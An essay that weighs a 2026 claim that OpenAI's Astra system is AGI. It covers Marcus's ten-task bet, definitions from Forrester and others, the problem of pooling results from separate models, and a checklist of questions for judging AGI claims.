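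According to gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus first called Astra pretty impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. By the time he replied to Huang, he apparently allowed Astra one or two, still far below eight. The later count comes from an online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, which adds that Marcus accused Nvidia of trying to redefine a scientific concept on its own.

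But Marcus's count doesn't settle the bet under its rules. The judges have to decide whether a task is technically feasible, and a system doesn't fail just because nobody has tried it on that task. Marcus's reply doesn't show that Astra would fail a proper attempt at, say, the film or the legal brief.

The pass mark is also much higher than ordinary human ability, and hardly anyone could reach it. Only six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that does all six still needs two of the four harder tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that some of the tasks require superintelligence, which is a fair complaint if AGI means matching people in general. Eight out of ten would be strong evidence of AGI, but a system could score lower and still be an AGI.

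Forrester's own standard is too low. Its first stage, "competent AGI", covers systems that act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, but a system that works in only one domain isn't general.

### A proof that another model found

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, so the discovery wasn't further evidence that Astra was AGI. As the AGI Society rightly pointed out, what several systems can do together isn't necessarily something that Astra can do.

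Results from different systems can't be pooled. Suppose there are ten tests and three systems. One passes tests 1 to 4, another passes 4 to 7, and another passes 7 to 10. "AI" has then passed all ten, although no system has passed more than four. A company could put all three behind one chat window, and they would count as a single system. Testers would still have to test the combined system, because the software might send a question to the wrong model, and a job that needs two abilities at once might fail when one model hands it to another.

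It is easy to make the same mistake with versions of one product. Someone might combine Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from one harness, its programming results from another and GPT-4.5's success in Turing's game. Together, those results describe a system that nobody has tested.

Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof counts in its favor and is relevant to the last task on Marcus and Brundage's list. They later suggested that passing this task should require 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

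### The case for accepting the claim

Some researchers thought general intelligence had arrived well before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued that it had (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring the human way of doing things, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They set out tiers of increasingly demanding evidence and considered the first two met. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they also warned that economic demands on language models can distort judgements about AGI. Huang's billion-dollar company is a good example of such a demand, since almost nobody has founded one.

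Their appeal to fair comparison is hard to dismiss. No person can do every intellectual task, and everyone makes silly mistakes, so gaps and mistakes don't automatically disqualify a machine. A reply called *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Under the definition used here, the difference matters. A ten-year-old has general intelligence but can't do most of the intellectual work adults do, and a machine at that level wouldn't be AGI.

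Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. By that definition, AGI arrived several years before Huang announced it. But the definition would also count models that were bad at nearly everything, and most people who hear "AGI has arrived" will not take it to mean that.

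The objections that Musser collected are less convincing than they first appear. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better than us, a standard that no human meets. Ben Goertzel tried Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. Given Goertzel's abilities, that is close to human-level performance. He also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, which would be a real gap, but he doesn't say how to test for one.

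The strongest argument for the claim is that Astra showed both breadth and the ability to learn. It did well at mathematics, computer use and professional work, and it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who finished them.

None of this shows that Astra can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks. Keeping its reasoning during a game doesn't show that it can learn a job over several weeks. The society's results include no direct test of how well Astra understands people. Its scores on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam don't establish that it meets the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter, particularly without human scores for comparison. Another expert interviewed by Information Age rejected the claim using OpenAI's definition. The evidence from September 2026 supports calling Astra an unusually general system but doesn't prove Huang's claim.

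### Questions to ask of any such claim

1. Which definition of AGI is the speaker using, and did they choose it before seeing the results?
2. Which model took each test, with what settings, prompt and surrounding software?
3. Did that same system produce all the results, or do some come from other models?
4. How did people do under the same conditions, and who were they?
5. Could the developer have prepared for these tasks or for close relatives of them?
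6. Which abilities in the definition has nobody tested?
7. What result would have made the speaker say that the system had failed?
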